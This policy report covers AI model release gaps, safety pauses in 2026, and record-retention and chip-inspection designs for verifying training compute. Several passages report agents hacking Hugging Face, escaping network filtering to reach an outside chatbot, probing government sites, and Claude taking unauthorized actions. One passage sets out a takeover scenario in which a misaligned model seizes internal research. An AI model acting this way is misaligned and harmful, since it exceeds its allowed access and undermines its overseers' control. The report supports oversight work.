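### Anthropic's 2026 models

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview come from Anthropic. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic gave a small number of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work and announced that it would not make the model generally available.

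Anthropic gave staff an early version of the model in February, 42 days before the partner release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives this interval as "at least six weeks", and Buck and Anders round it to a month. The interval does not measure the gap between the end of training and release, because Anthropic tested a later, final snapshot for its system card, and the last update could have come at any point in those six weeks. The time from the end of pretraining to the partner release was probably longer than 42 days, since Anthropic would normally have finished pretraining before giving the model to staff.

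The gap between training and release cannot be calculated for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because no date for the end of their training appears to be public. The public dates concern access to the models. Thompson records that Anthropic suspended both on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive named them, while more than 200 companies kept access. The suspension is a reason for a rule to count from a model's first release, because if the model's return to the market counted as a new release, the training records would be months older by the time an inspector asked for them.

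### The newest training data as an upper limit

The EU's training-data summaries provide indirect evidence of when training ended. In one field, the developer gives the latest date on which it collected data for the model. A developer can't train on data before collecting it, so if it collected the last of the data on day *D*, training ended on day *D* or later. The release gap is therefore at most the time from *D* to release.

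GPT-6 Astra's summary gives a date of 6 August 2026, 28 days before the model entered the EU market. GPT-5.5's summary gives only the month, February 2026. The limit is 54 days if counted from 28 February, or 81 days, the safe maximum, if counted from 1 February.

Both figures depend on careless wording. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5's data came from varying periods, "with some data collected no later than February 2026". Read literally, this would be true even if OpenAI had stopped collecting data in December or continued into March. Because the field is for the latest date, OpenAI most likely meant that its newest data was from February, but the 81-day limit holds only if that is what it meant. Astra's summary uses the same phrase with an exact day, so it has the same ambiguity.

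In a 1 August statement that Thompson quotes, OpenAI credited several mathematical results to "an internal version of Astra". Staff were using some version of the model at least 33 days before release, and five days before the latest date in the training-data summary. These dates suggest that OpenAI kept training Astra after staff began using it, so an inspector who measured from first internal use would overestimate the release gap.

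Altman's account is harder to reconcile with the summary. 梦晨 (2026), in *奥特曼：GPT-6早训练完了，更更更强的模型很快发布*, reported on 6 September that he had described Astra's training as finished long before. If the newest training data dated from 6 August, training had finished at most a month earlier. He may have meant pretraining, or the date in the summary may be later than the newest data OpenAI used.

Sources also disagree about which model a pause in August affected. Thompson's entry for Astra lists a break in reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August, but according to 梦晨, the pause for safety reasons affected a future model. If Thompson is right that Astra's training resumed on 28 August, the release gap was no more than six days. If Altman is right, it could have been up to 28 days, or longer if the summary's date is wrong. Altman is in a better position to know, but neither account gives the date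 of the last update.

The summaries can also help to date pretraining, if we assume that the newest pages OpenAI crawled went into it. OpenAI's web crawler collected data for GPT-5.5 until about December 2025, and for Astra until about May 2026. On that assumption, pretraining ended at most 143 days before GPT-5.5's release and at most 125 days before Astra's. OpenAI could have saved the newest pages for a later stage, in which case pretraining might have ended earlier. Thompson estimates that Astra's pretraining ran from about January to July 2026. That would put the first training step seven or eight months before release, but the estimate isn't OpenAI's, and Thompson's reading of Altman's remark about Abilene may have influenced it.

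### Outside testing as a lower limit

Outside evaluators can show that a model existed by a certain date. An evaluator needs a version that can follow instructions, so the developer has normally finished pretraining, and at least some post-training, before granting access. The time from the end of pretraining to release is therefore at least as long as the time from first access to release.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects access dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the author spot-checked and corrected it, so anyone relying on a particular date should look up the original. The list also covers only models whose testers published some information about timing.

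The longest recent gap with exact dates is for GPT-5. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, 28 days before the release on 7 August. For GPT-5.5, the gap was at least 21 days, counting from SecureBio's first test on 2 April. Outside testers received Anthropic's models closer to release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and began testing Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before launch. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would probably have taken too long.

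These minimums can be far below the true figure. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI released it. The research behind o1 was at least ten months old by then, but someone who knew only that date might have thought the system was new. Developers choose when to give evaluators access, so a late start may mean only that the developer allowed little time for testing.

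Some sources give the length of an evaluator's access period but not its start date. METR, for example, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. If all seven days fell before release, a testable version existed at least a week before then, but METR's access could have come much earlier.

A model's weights can still change after testing starts. Outside testers of GPT-4o worked from early March to late June 2024 on versions from different stages of training. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so testing began about ten weeks before launch and continued for more than a month after it.

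For this reason, the two indirect methods can't be combined into a single range. For GPT-5.5, one gives a minimum of 21 days between the end of pretraining and release, and the other gives a maximum of 81 days between the last update and release. Both limits would hold if OpenAI had finished pretraining 100 days before release and made its last update 10 days before, though neither gap is between 21 and 81 days.

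### The gaps side by side

The table lists the two dates behind each figure. Only the rows based on training data put a limit on the release gap itself.

| Model | Counted from | Counted to | Interval | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, 8 August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | 218 days | Fair: a message OpenAI's president reposted four years later |
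| First Claude | When Anthropic could have launched it, late 2022 at the latest | First release | About 6 months | Fair: Amodei's recollection, without exact dates |
| o1 | Q* already in existence, November 2023 | First release, 12 September 2024 | About 10 months | Poor: start of a research project, not a training date |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Training", January–April 2024 | Release, June or October 2024 | 2–9 months | Poor: unclear which version and which stage |
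| GPT-4o | First outside testing, early March 2024 | Release, 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks | Fair: approximate start, training still under way |
| GPT-5 | First outside testing, 10 July 2025 | Release, 7 August 2025 | 28 days | Good for access, silent on the last update |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First version to Apollo, 24 January 2026 | Release, 5 February 2026 | 12 days | Good for access, silent on the last update |
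| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Good: Anthropic's own dates, but for an early version |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining over by 24 March 2026 | General release, 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days | Fair: press report of a leaked memo |
| GPT-5.5 | Newest training data, February 2026 | General release, 23 April 2026 | At most 54–81 days | Fair: official document, loose wording |
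| GPT-5.6 Sol | Announcement, 26 June 2026 | Release, 9 July 2026 | 13 days | Poor: dates from Thompson, no training date |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal use by 1 August 2026 | Limited release, 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days | Good that a version existed, silent on the last update |
| GPT-6 Astra | Newest training data, 6 August 2026 | Limited release, 3 September 2026 | At most 28 days | Fair: official document, exact day, loose wording |

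No comparable training dates appear to be public for Google's Gemini 4 models or OpenAI's later GPT-6 versions. Their exact release dates are known, but the gap can't be calculated from those alone.

### Whether the gaps are shrinking

Buck and Anders argue that AI companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, mainly because of competition. When OpenAI had a clear lead, it could hold back GPT-4 for months without losing much. A developer with close rivals loses customers while it waits, and its model may no longer be the best when it comes out. They doubt that holding back a leading model for seven months would still be viable for OpenAI. They also guess that an AI company's employees are 2.5 months ahead of outsiders in useful knowledge of all kinds, including safety methods, but this figure is not an estimate of the gap before release.

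The table seems to support them, but its longest waits are measured from the earliest events, and a fair comparison needs the same starting point. Figures measured from the end of pretraining exist only for GPT-4, at 218 days, and GPT-5.5, at 30 or more. If the newest pages went into pretraining, the crawler dates put GPT-5.5's maximum at 143 days. That is still 75 days shorter than GPT-4's wait, so the time from pretraining to release probably fell at OpenAI between 2023 and 2026. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, however, and the same comparison isn't possible for other developers.

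Frequent releases are weak evidence of a short gap between training and release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 49 days after GPT-5.4, and Axios wrote at the launch that AI releases were getting faster. But a developer that works on several models at once can release one every seven weeks and still hold each for six months after training.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests longer waits for the most capable models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced tests that a model must pass before staff can use it and an initial period of restricted internal use (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). In late August, TIME reported that Astra's release depended on clearing new safeguards and that OpenAI's leaders wouldn't estimate the effect on the launch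 date. Astra came out eight days later, so the extra wait may have been brief in that case. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company had pulled its next model, GPT-6.1.

Governments may also add to the wait. The Information, quoted by Thompson, reported that Astra was supposed to be the first model to go through a planned US framework under which developers submit models to the federal government before release. A review that applied to every American developer would weaken the competitive argument for short gaps, since a company's American rivals would have to wait too. Buck and Anders say the trend could also reverse if one company used its own models to speed up its research and pulled well ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release its models and might prefer to keep the best ones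 for itself.

Part of the apparent decline could also arise because the gap can't be measured until a model is released, so recent figures leave out every model that is still waiting. Suppose a developer finishes one model a month, and releases half of them after one month and half after eight. An analyst who looked only at models finished in the last three months would find that all those already released had waited one month. With the slower half missing, the developer would seem to have stopped holding models back. The short gaps of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that no developer is now holding a model for as long as OpenAI held GPT-4.

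## Allowing for pauses and models that are never released

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly interrupted work on their newest models for safety reasons. How much an interruption adds to the retention period depends on when it happens. A pause during training lengthens the training span, and a hold on a finished model lengthens the release gap. A delay before the first training step lengthens neither. Some models are never released to the public, so a rule that counts from release can't be applied to them.

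### Pauses during training

After its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI reports in its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs first.

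OpenAI describes both a two-week pause for models it meant to deploy and a longer hold on a run it had not started, which may explain why Thompson linked the summer pause to GPT-6 Astra and 梦晨 linked it to a future model. OpenAI's statement names no model for either and gives no dates. But it describes the two-week pause in the past tense, which fits poorly with Thompson's dates of 14 to 28 August. The six-day limit on Astra's release gap relies on those dates, so it is doubtful.

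OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that on 20 September an agent exploited weak network filtering in its training environment to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

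That pause lasted 11 days if OpenAI stopped training on the day of the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause six days. The longer figure is safer for setting a retention period.

A model in training during both pauses would have lost up to 25 days. The hypothetical model that trained for four months needed nine months of records, and would need almost ten with 25 days of pauses. Under a nine-month rule, the log would be missing the first 25 days of training, about a fifth of the work, but would include the 25 days of pauses.

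These two pauses came within about three months. At the same rate, a nine-month training span would include about 75 days of pauses. Two pauses are too few for a forecast, but Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so allowing no time for pauses would be hard to defend.

A partial pause may delay the end of training by less than the length of the pause. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks on models it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of this training later resumed, while some environments stayed paused until staff could review them or update the monitoring tools. Training may still have finished on schedule if Anthropic trained the models on other tasks in the meantime,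 but the delay could have been as long as the pause if the models needed the paused environments before they were finished.

New safeguards can also slow training without stopping it. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, which includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. If generating attempts is the slowest part of a 30-day stage and the developer adds no chips, the existing chips have to do 1.2 times the work, so the stage takes 36 days.

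### Delays before training starts

Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company wanted more time to improve the model's safeguards and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei considers the delay a large sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

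The delay does not lengthen the next model's training span, because the first training step and every record after it come six weeks later. But if Anthropic had already generated private training data by November, those records will be at least six weeks older by the time the inspector arrives. The delay could also keep an older base model in use for longer, which would lengthen the histories of any models Anthropic builds on it in the meantime.

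OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run had not started either, but if OpenAI had already pretrained the model for it, each day on hold added a day to the training span and to the age of the pretraining records. A delay lengthens the time that records need to be kept unless it comes before the first step of all training, including pretraining.

### Holds after training

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. A finished model's release gap grows for as long as the model waits, but a release to selected partners could still end the gap, because the pause applies to general release.

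Some pauses affect both training and testing. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It could not rule out that Astra was able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause could delay any release.

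Eleven days later, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. Stopping a training job lengthens the training span, while stopping a test of finished weights lengthens the release gap. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay to assign to each, but the retention formula uses only the sum of the two.

| Interruption in 2026 | Length | Interval it lengthens |
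|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | About 14 days | Training span |
| OpenAI's September pause | 6–11 days | Training span |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Unknown | Training span, if the base model already existed |
| Anthropic's pause of high-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Training span, by some or all of that time |
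| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Neither |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Unknown | Release gap |

### Waiting periods for AI research

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. This waiting period does not itself delay release. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the commitment, which Anthropic calls an experiment. The aim is to slow a loop in which each model helps build a better one before people have had time to examine it.

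In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI improving itself. The Straits Times reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

Neither wait necessarily delays release, because both restrict only the developer's use of the model in its own research. The developer could still test the model or sell access to it. If testing takes 30 days after the last training step, a 14-day wait ends before testing does. Under a 90-day wait, the developer could release the model on day 30 and start using it for capability research on day 90.

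A developer might choose to hold the model back anyway, because rivals could otherwise use it in their research before its own staff could. If it held the model until the 90-day wait ended, the release gap would grow from 30 days to 90, and a retention rule written alongside such a law would have to allow for the extra 60 days. But the wait could also encourage an earlier release, because a model that can't yet help with the developer's research is worth more on the market than in the laboratory.

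The waits may not slow research by much. Gould and Bostock tested them in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. For retention, slower research mostly means that later models start training later, which doesn't lengthen their spans.

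Enforcing a wait of 14 or 90 days would, however, require someone to record when training ended, a date that outsiders rarely have. The developer would also need a rule for early versions. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before the final snapshot existed, and a ban that starts "after training" doesn't clearly cover that kind of use.

### Whether holding models back is wise

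Future release gaps depend partly on an unsettled debate about safety. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, argues against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. Its author fears that the decisive step towards an AI takeover would come inside a company, when a model with bad goals takes over the research and builds its successor. It may be too late to intervene by the time anyone considers releasing that successor.

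On this view, a long delay before public release makes matters worse. The company keeps improving its private models while everyone else sees only old ones, so governments and the public have less warning. A few people also have sole use of the strongest systems, and outside safety researchers can't study them. Giving access to selected partners would recover only some of the benefits of public release. The author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because they judged that it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

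Supporters of holding models back can point to harms that don't require an AI takeover. A public model may help criminals attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and a delay gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI had this kind of concern about Astra. Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on its developer's willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong. Competitors can also use a public model to speed up their own research or train on its outputs, which the post's author considers perhaps the strongest objection to early release.

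The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but argues that repeated delays could end in a sudden jump in what the public can use, leaving society less prepared than if models had arrived gradually. The disagreement is therefore about whether the more urgent danger is what outsiders might do with a model or what the developer might do with it in private.

A particular model could be released early or held back, depending on which side wins the argument. Early release would shorten the release gap, but slowing development, the author's preferred alternative, could lengthen the training span. Holding a model back would lengthen the gap, perhaps without limit. Someone setting a retention period therefore can't assume that safety policy will always lengthen or always shorten the total of training span and release gap.

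### Models with no release date

Some models are never released. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI will not resume the training run involved in the September incident and plans to start a new one with more measures to keep the model's behaviour in line with its task. If the new run reuses none of the old weights, the old run is not part of the new model's training history. An inspector might still want the old run's records, to check how large it was and whether OpenAI abandoned the weights.

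Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, and used it as a teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models. According to press reports that July, Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because of poor results in internal tests. Meta is not known to have released it since. An inspector could still have had good reason to examine it, because Meta released the smaller models that Behemoth helped train.

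A developer can also keep a model private because it is too capable. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public for this reason, and *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the model was still not public four months after staff first used it. Selected partners had access, but a company could keep such a model entirely to itself and use it to build its successors. An inspector would have at least as much reason to examine that model as a released one.

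Existing rules often apply only if a model is released. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report before it publicly deploys a new frontier model, but it doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps inside the company. The EU's 10-year documentation period doesn't cover unreleased models either.

A record-retention rule tied to a model's release would fail if the model were never released. If the duty to keep records began at release, the operator could delete them at any time and leave inspectors with nothing. If the rule instead required operators to keep records until a year after release, they would have to pay to store an abandoned run's records forever, even though nobody uses the model.

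### When the retention clock should start

A clock can instead start when a chip creates each record, when staff first use the model, or when training ends. Suppose a developer trains a model for four months, lets staff use it from month 3 and releases it in month 7. The table shows when the first training record would expire if the operator had to keep records for 12 months from each event. The second column of results adds a three-month pause in month 2, which delays every later event by three months. In the last column, the developer abandons the run in month 2, before staff have used the model.

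| Clock starts at | Normal release | Three-month pause | Finished but never released | Abandoned in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record creation | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| First internal use | Month 15 | Month 18 | Month 15 | Never |
| End of training | Month 16 | Month 19 | Month 16 | Month 14 |
| Release | Month 19 | Month 22 | Never | Never |

If the retention period starts when a record is created, every record has an expiry date, whatever happens to the model. The operator needs only a timestamp, so a cloud company can apply the rule without knowing what its customers are training. A developer also can't change the date by redefining an event. But the period keeps running during a pause, so it has to include an allowance for pauses from the start. If a pause is longer than the allowance, the inspector will lose the earliest records.

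Starting the retention period when training ends solves that problem, because no records expire during the run. The records also expire together, so the earliest ones don't disappear while the inspector is still deciding what to examine. But the operator has to know which records belong to which model, and somebody has to decide when training ended. A developer could describe an abandoned run as paused and keep its records indefinitely, which would be expensive but wouldn't harm an inspection. The more serious risk is that a developer declares a run finished, waits for the records to expire, and then resumes training from the saved weights.

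First internal use is the hardest event to define. Employees may try an early version weeks before the last update, and access can widen in stages. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic pushed back the "full" internal deployment of one model, so some staff may already have been using it. Developers also run the model during reinforcement learning to generate attempts, and a definition would have to distinguish that from ordinary use. Even with a good definition, a period counted from first internal use would never begin if the developer abandoned the run before anyone used the resulting model.

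A developer could still have to notify a regulator when its staff begin using a new frontier model, so that someone outside the company knows the model exists. The retention period wouldn't have to depend on that date, so an error in the date wouldn't cause any records to be lost.

The most practical rule is probably for operators to delete records a fixed time after they are created, unless the developer wants to resume a paused run or build on its weights. In that case, the developer would have to keep that run's records for longer. This extends the condition already suggested for reused base models. Suppose the fixed period is 12 months and a run stops for nine months after its first month. The developer could resume it in month 10, but would have to keep the first month's records past month 12 until the finished model had been open to inspection for a set time. If the developer let those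 records expire, it would have to start again from random weights or from another model whose records it still held.

Cloud customers would need to tell their provider which records to keep, and an inspector would need to check that a supposedly new run did not use old weights. Shavit's random-seed test could help with this. The operator could delete everything from an abandoned run on the ordinary schedule.

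None of these clocks would alert an inspector to a secret model. Unless something other than a release prompted an inspection, the model's records could expire on schedule before anyone looked at them.

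## Choosing when inspections take place

Inspectors who visit on a schedule can examine models that a developer never releases, and the schedule changes how long the operator must keep its records. Shavit's 2023 proposal sets out a detailed design for such visits, including a formula for the number of chips to check.

### Checking a random sample of chips

An inspector first needs to know which chips exist. Under the proposal, governments would monitor the small number of factories that can make advanced chips and enter each chip's owner in a shared directory. Owners would report sales and losses. Without the directory, a developer could train on chips that no inspector knew about.

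When a chip's firmware, or built-in software, takes a random snapshot of the weights, it saves the snapshot's fingerprint in memory that nothing else can write to, or sends it to a server the inspector trusts. If it uses a server, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. The operator stores the copied weights, and the developer keeps a training transcript for every run so it can later explain any snapshot. Small runs need transcripts too, because an unexplained snapshot could have come from a run of any size.

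The developer periodically reports the fingerprints from its chips along with hashes of the matching transcripts. The inspector picks chips at random from the directory and examines them in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector checks each serial number to see whether the operator still has the right chip, compares the stored fingerprints with the reported ones, and looks for tampering. Shavit considers this physical check necessary because an operator with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, although most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

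The last step tests the transcripts without showing them to the inspector. The developer loads its data, settings and weights into a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. Software on the cluster confirms that the files match the hashes reported earlier, re-runs the segments the inspector chose, and outputs only a pass or a fail. Forging a transcript is risky because the developer has to commit to it before knowing which tests the inspector will use.

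### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to check every chip, because one snapshot can expose a run that used a thousand. Shavit's formula for the sample size can be written in two lines:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ ÷ *T*)

*q* = [*H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × [1 − exp(−*f* × *T*ₘ)]

The symbol *q*, added here, is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot from it. The table defines the other symbols and gives their values for a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022.

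| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to check in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| *p* | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Compute above which a run counts as large | 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *a* | Compute one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| *C* | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| *T* | Length of the run | 30 days |
| *T*ₘ | Monitoring period, which is also the longest a finished run should go undetected | 30 days |
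| *f* | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The run needs *H* ÷ *a*, or about 29,600 chip-days, which is 988 chips for 30 days. A chip picked at random from the 100,000 has a 0.99% chance of being used in the run. Each chip takes three snapshots in 30 days on average, but the timing is random, so about 5% of chips take none. Multiplying 0.99% by the 95% of chips that take at least one snapshot gives a *q* of 0.94%.

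The chance that all *s* checks miss is (1 − *q*) to the power *s*. It falls to 10% when *s* is about 244, so inspectors have to check about 244 chips a month, or some 2,970 a year. Shavit's table has 2,980, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

Larger runs are easier to detect because they occupy more chips. Inspectors would need 771 checks a year to detect a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the same operator, but 24,300, equal to nearly a quarter of the operator's chips, to detect one the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP).

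A developer gains little by training slowly on fewer chips to avoid detection. If the PaLM-sized run lasted 90 days, it would need only 329 chips, but inspectors would have three monthly chances to find one of them and would still sample about 245 chips each month. Shavit calculates that even stretching a run to 100 times its original length would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

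The formula also assumes that every chip works at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the developer would need 2.5 times as many chips, and the monthly sample would fall to about 97. However, a snapshot from early in a run can't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice *H*. To catch runs as small as PaLM, inspectors would have to set *H* at half of PaLM's compute, which doubles the full-speed sample to about 490.

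### If snapshots expire

Shavit assumes the fingerprints stay on a chip after the run ends, but a retention rule might let the operator delete them. The calculation below extends the formula and isn't part of the 2023 proposal.

Suppose the system deletes each snapshot after *R* days, and *R* is shorter than the monitoring period. A sampled chip can then hold only snapshots from the last *R* days, so exp(−*f* × *T*ₘ) becomes exp(−*f* × *R*). For the PaLM-sized run, this gives:

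| Snapshots kept for | Chance that a participating chip still holds one | Chips to check per month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% | 244 |
| 14 days | 75% | About 310 |
| 7 days | 50% | About 460 |
| 1 day | 10% | About 2,450 |

The figures for the shorter periods are valid only if inspectors check the chips before the run ends or on its last day. If the system keeps snapshots for 7 days and inspectors come once a month, a run that ended 8 days before the visit leaves nothing to find, even if they check all 100,000 chips. Spreading the 460 checks over the month, about 15 a day, would solve this and keep the chance of detection at about 90%.

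Taking snapshots more often would also compensate for early deletion. At 0.43 snapshots a day instead of 0.1, a chip would again have a 95% chance of holding one from the last week. But this would interrupt the chip more often, and perhaps all the chips working with it, so it would be simpler to keep the small fingerprints for longer.

### Finding a run and adding up its compute

To detect a large run, an inspector needs one surviving snapshot and the transcript of the training that produced it. The weights at any moment depend on all the training before them, so an inspector can trace a snapshot from the last week back to the first day if the transcript goes back that far. The operator could delete old snapshots after inspectors had had a chance to see them, but the developer would have to keep the transcript for the whole training history. If the developer had deleted the early part, the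 inspector would know that some training had taken place but not how much. Shavit would treat a developer's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which gives developers a reason to keep the transcript.

Adding up a run's total compute requires every record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "compute accounting". The inspector verifies the operator's registry of chip use, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

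Missing records can prevent an operator from showing that it stayed under a compute limit. Ten thousand H100s provide 300,000 chip-days in a month. If the inspector can verify 97% of them, the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the other 9,000, so the operator can show that it stayed under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If a week of records has expired, 70,000 chip-days are unaccounted for, enough for 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and even an operator that had complied could not show it.

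What inspectors need to establish depends on the rule they enforce. If a treaty banned all training at a site and allowed only inference, a single training record would prove a violation. If it allowed training up to a limit, inspectors would need totals. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking training is arguably harder but would let some of it continue. Checking training also requires sites to keep records for longer, because inspectors have to measure how much permitted training has taken place.

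Neither task is complete if some chips are hidden. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors have to rule out hidden compute even when checking compliance with rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company that had promised to wait before using a new model internally could break that promise on chips the auditors couldn't see. Keeping records for longer doesn't help, because it only preserves records from chips that already keep them.

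### Three ways to time inspections

When a release prompts the inspection, the retention period *R* has to cover the training span, release gap and inspection delay, so it depends on a release date the developer controls. The advantage is that inspectors examine only released models.

If inspectors instead come at a fixed interval, the release date no longer matters. The worst case is a run that ends just after a visit. When the run ends, its first record is as old as the training span, and the operator must keep that record for one more interval until the inspectors return. *R* must therefore cover the training span plus one interval, assuming inspectors can order the operator to stop deleting records on the day they arrive.

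In the third arrangement, inspectors take copies at every visit. A record made just after one visit has to last until inspectors copy it at the next, so *R* must cover one interval between visits plus collection time. Collection time counts here because the operator keeps deleting old records while the inspectors work. *R* doesn't depend on the training span, so a long pause or a reused base model doesn't affect how long the operator keeps its records.

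The table again uses the invented model with a training span of 4 months, a release gap of 3 months and an inspection delay of 2 months. The other assumptions are that scheduled visits take place every 3 months and that copying takes half a month.

| Arrangement | *R* must cover | 4-month span | 10-month span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release prompts the inspection | Span + gap + delay | 9 months | 15 months |
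| Fixed interval, no copies | Span + interval | 7 months | 13 months |
| Copies at every visit | Interval + collection time | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

Scheduled visits without copies shorten *R* only if the interval between visits is less than the release gap plus the inspection delay, which is 5 months in this example. With annual visits, *R* would be 16 months for the shorter run, much longer than under the release rule, but the visits would also cover models that the developer never released.

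Surprise visits are harder for a developer to plan around, but a retention rule needs an upper limit on the time between visits. If visits came purely at random, once every 3 months on average, there would be about a 14% chance of none in the 6 months after a run ended. No fixed retention period *R* could then guarantee a complete history. Inspectors could guarantee one visit per quarter and add surprise visits in between.

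Copying shifts the burden of long storage to the inspector. The inspector can't know which of this month's runs will produce a base model that a developer reuses next year, so it has to keep the copies for as long as the longest history the rule is meant to cover. For a family like DeepSeek-V3, that is more than a year. An agency holding such copies from every developer would also be an attractive target for spies.

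Inspectors can reduce that risk by taking only hashes, but hashes are of little use once the operator has deleted the original records. The shorter period in the table therefore applies only to records that inspectors copy in full.

A mixed arrangement is probably best. Inspectors could copy small, less sensitive records, such as fingerprints and chip-hours, at every visit. The developer could keep large, secret records, such as training data and intermediate weights, for the training span plus one interval between visits. A release could still prompt an extra visit.

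Any of these arrangements should let inspectors halt the deletion of evidence during a dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The inspector could request clarification, then conduct a focused investigation of a particular site, and in extreme cases demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters. Each step takes time, and without a halt the evidence could be deleted before the dispute is resolved.

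### What later proposals recommend

Proposals since 2024 range from occasional visits to permanent supervision. *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* includes both. Inspectors could visit declared data centres to examine chip activity logs and training transcripts, or be present at all times to catch violations such as hardware tampering.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares its continuous monitoring with American meat inspection, where a plant can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. If monitoring systems copied records continuously, the interval between visits would shrink almost to zero. The operator could then delete its own copies within days, but the monitoring body would have to store the records.

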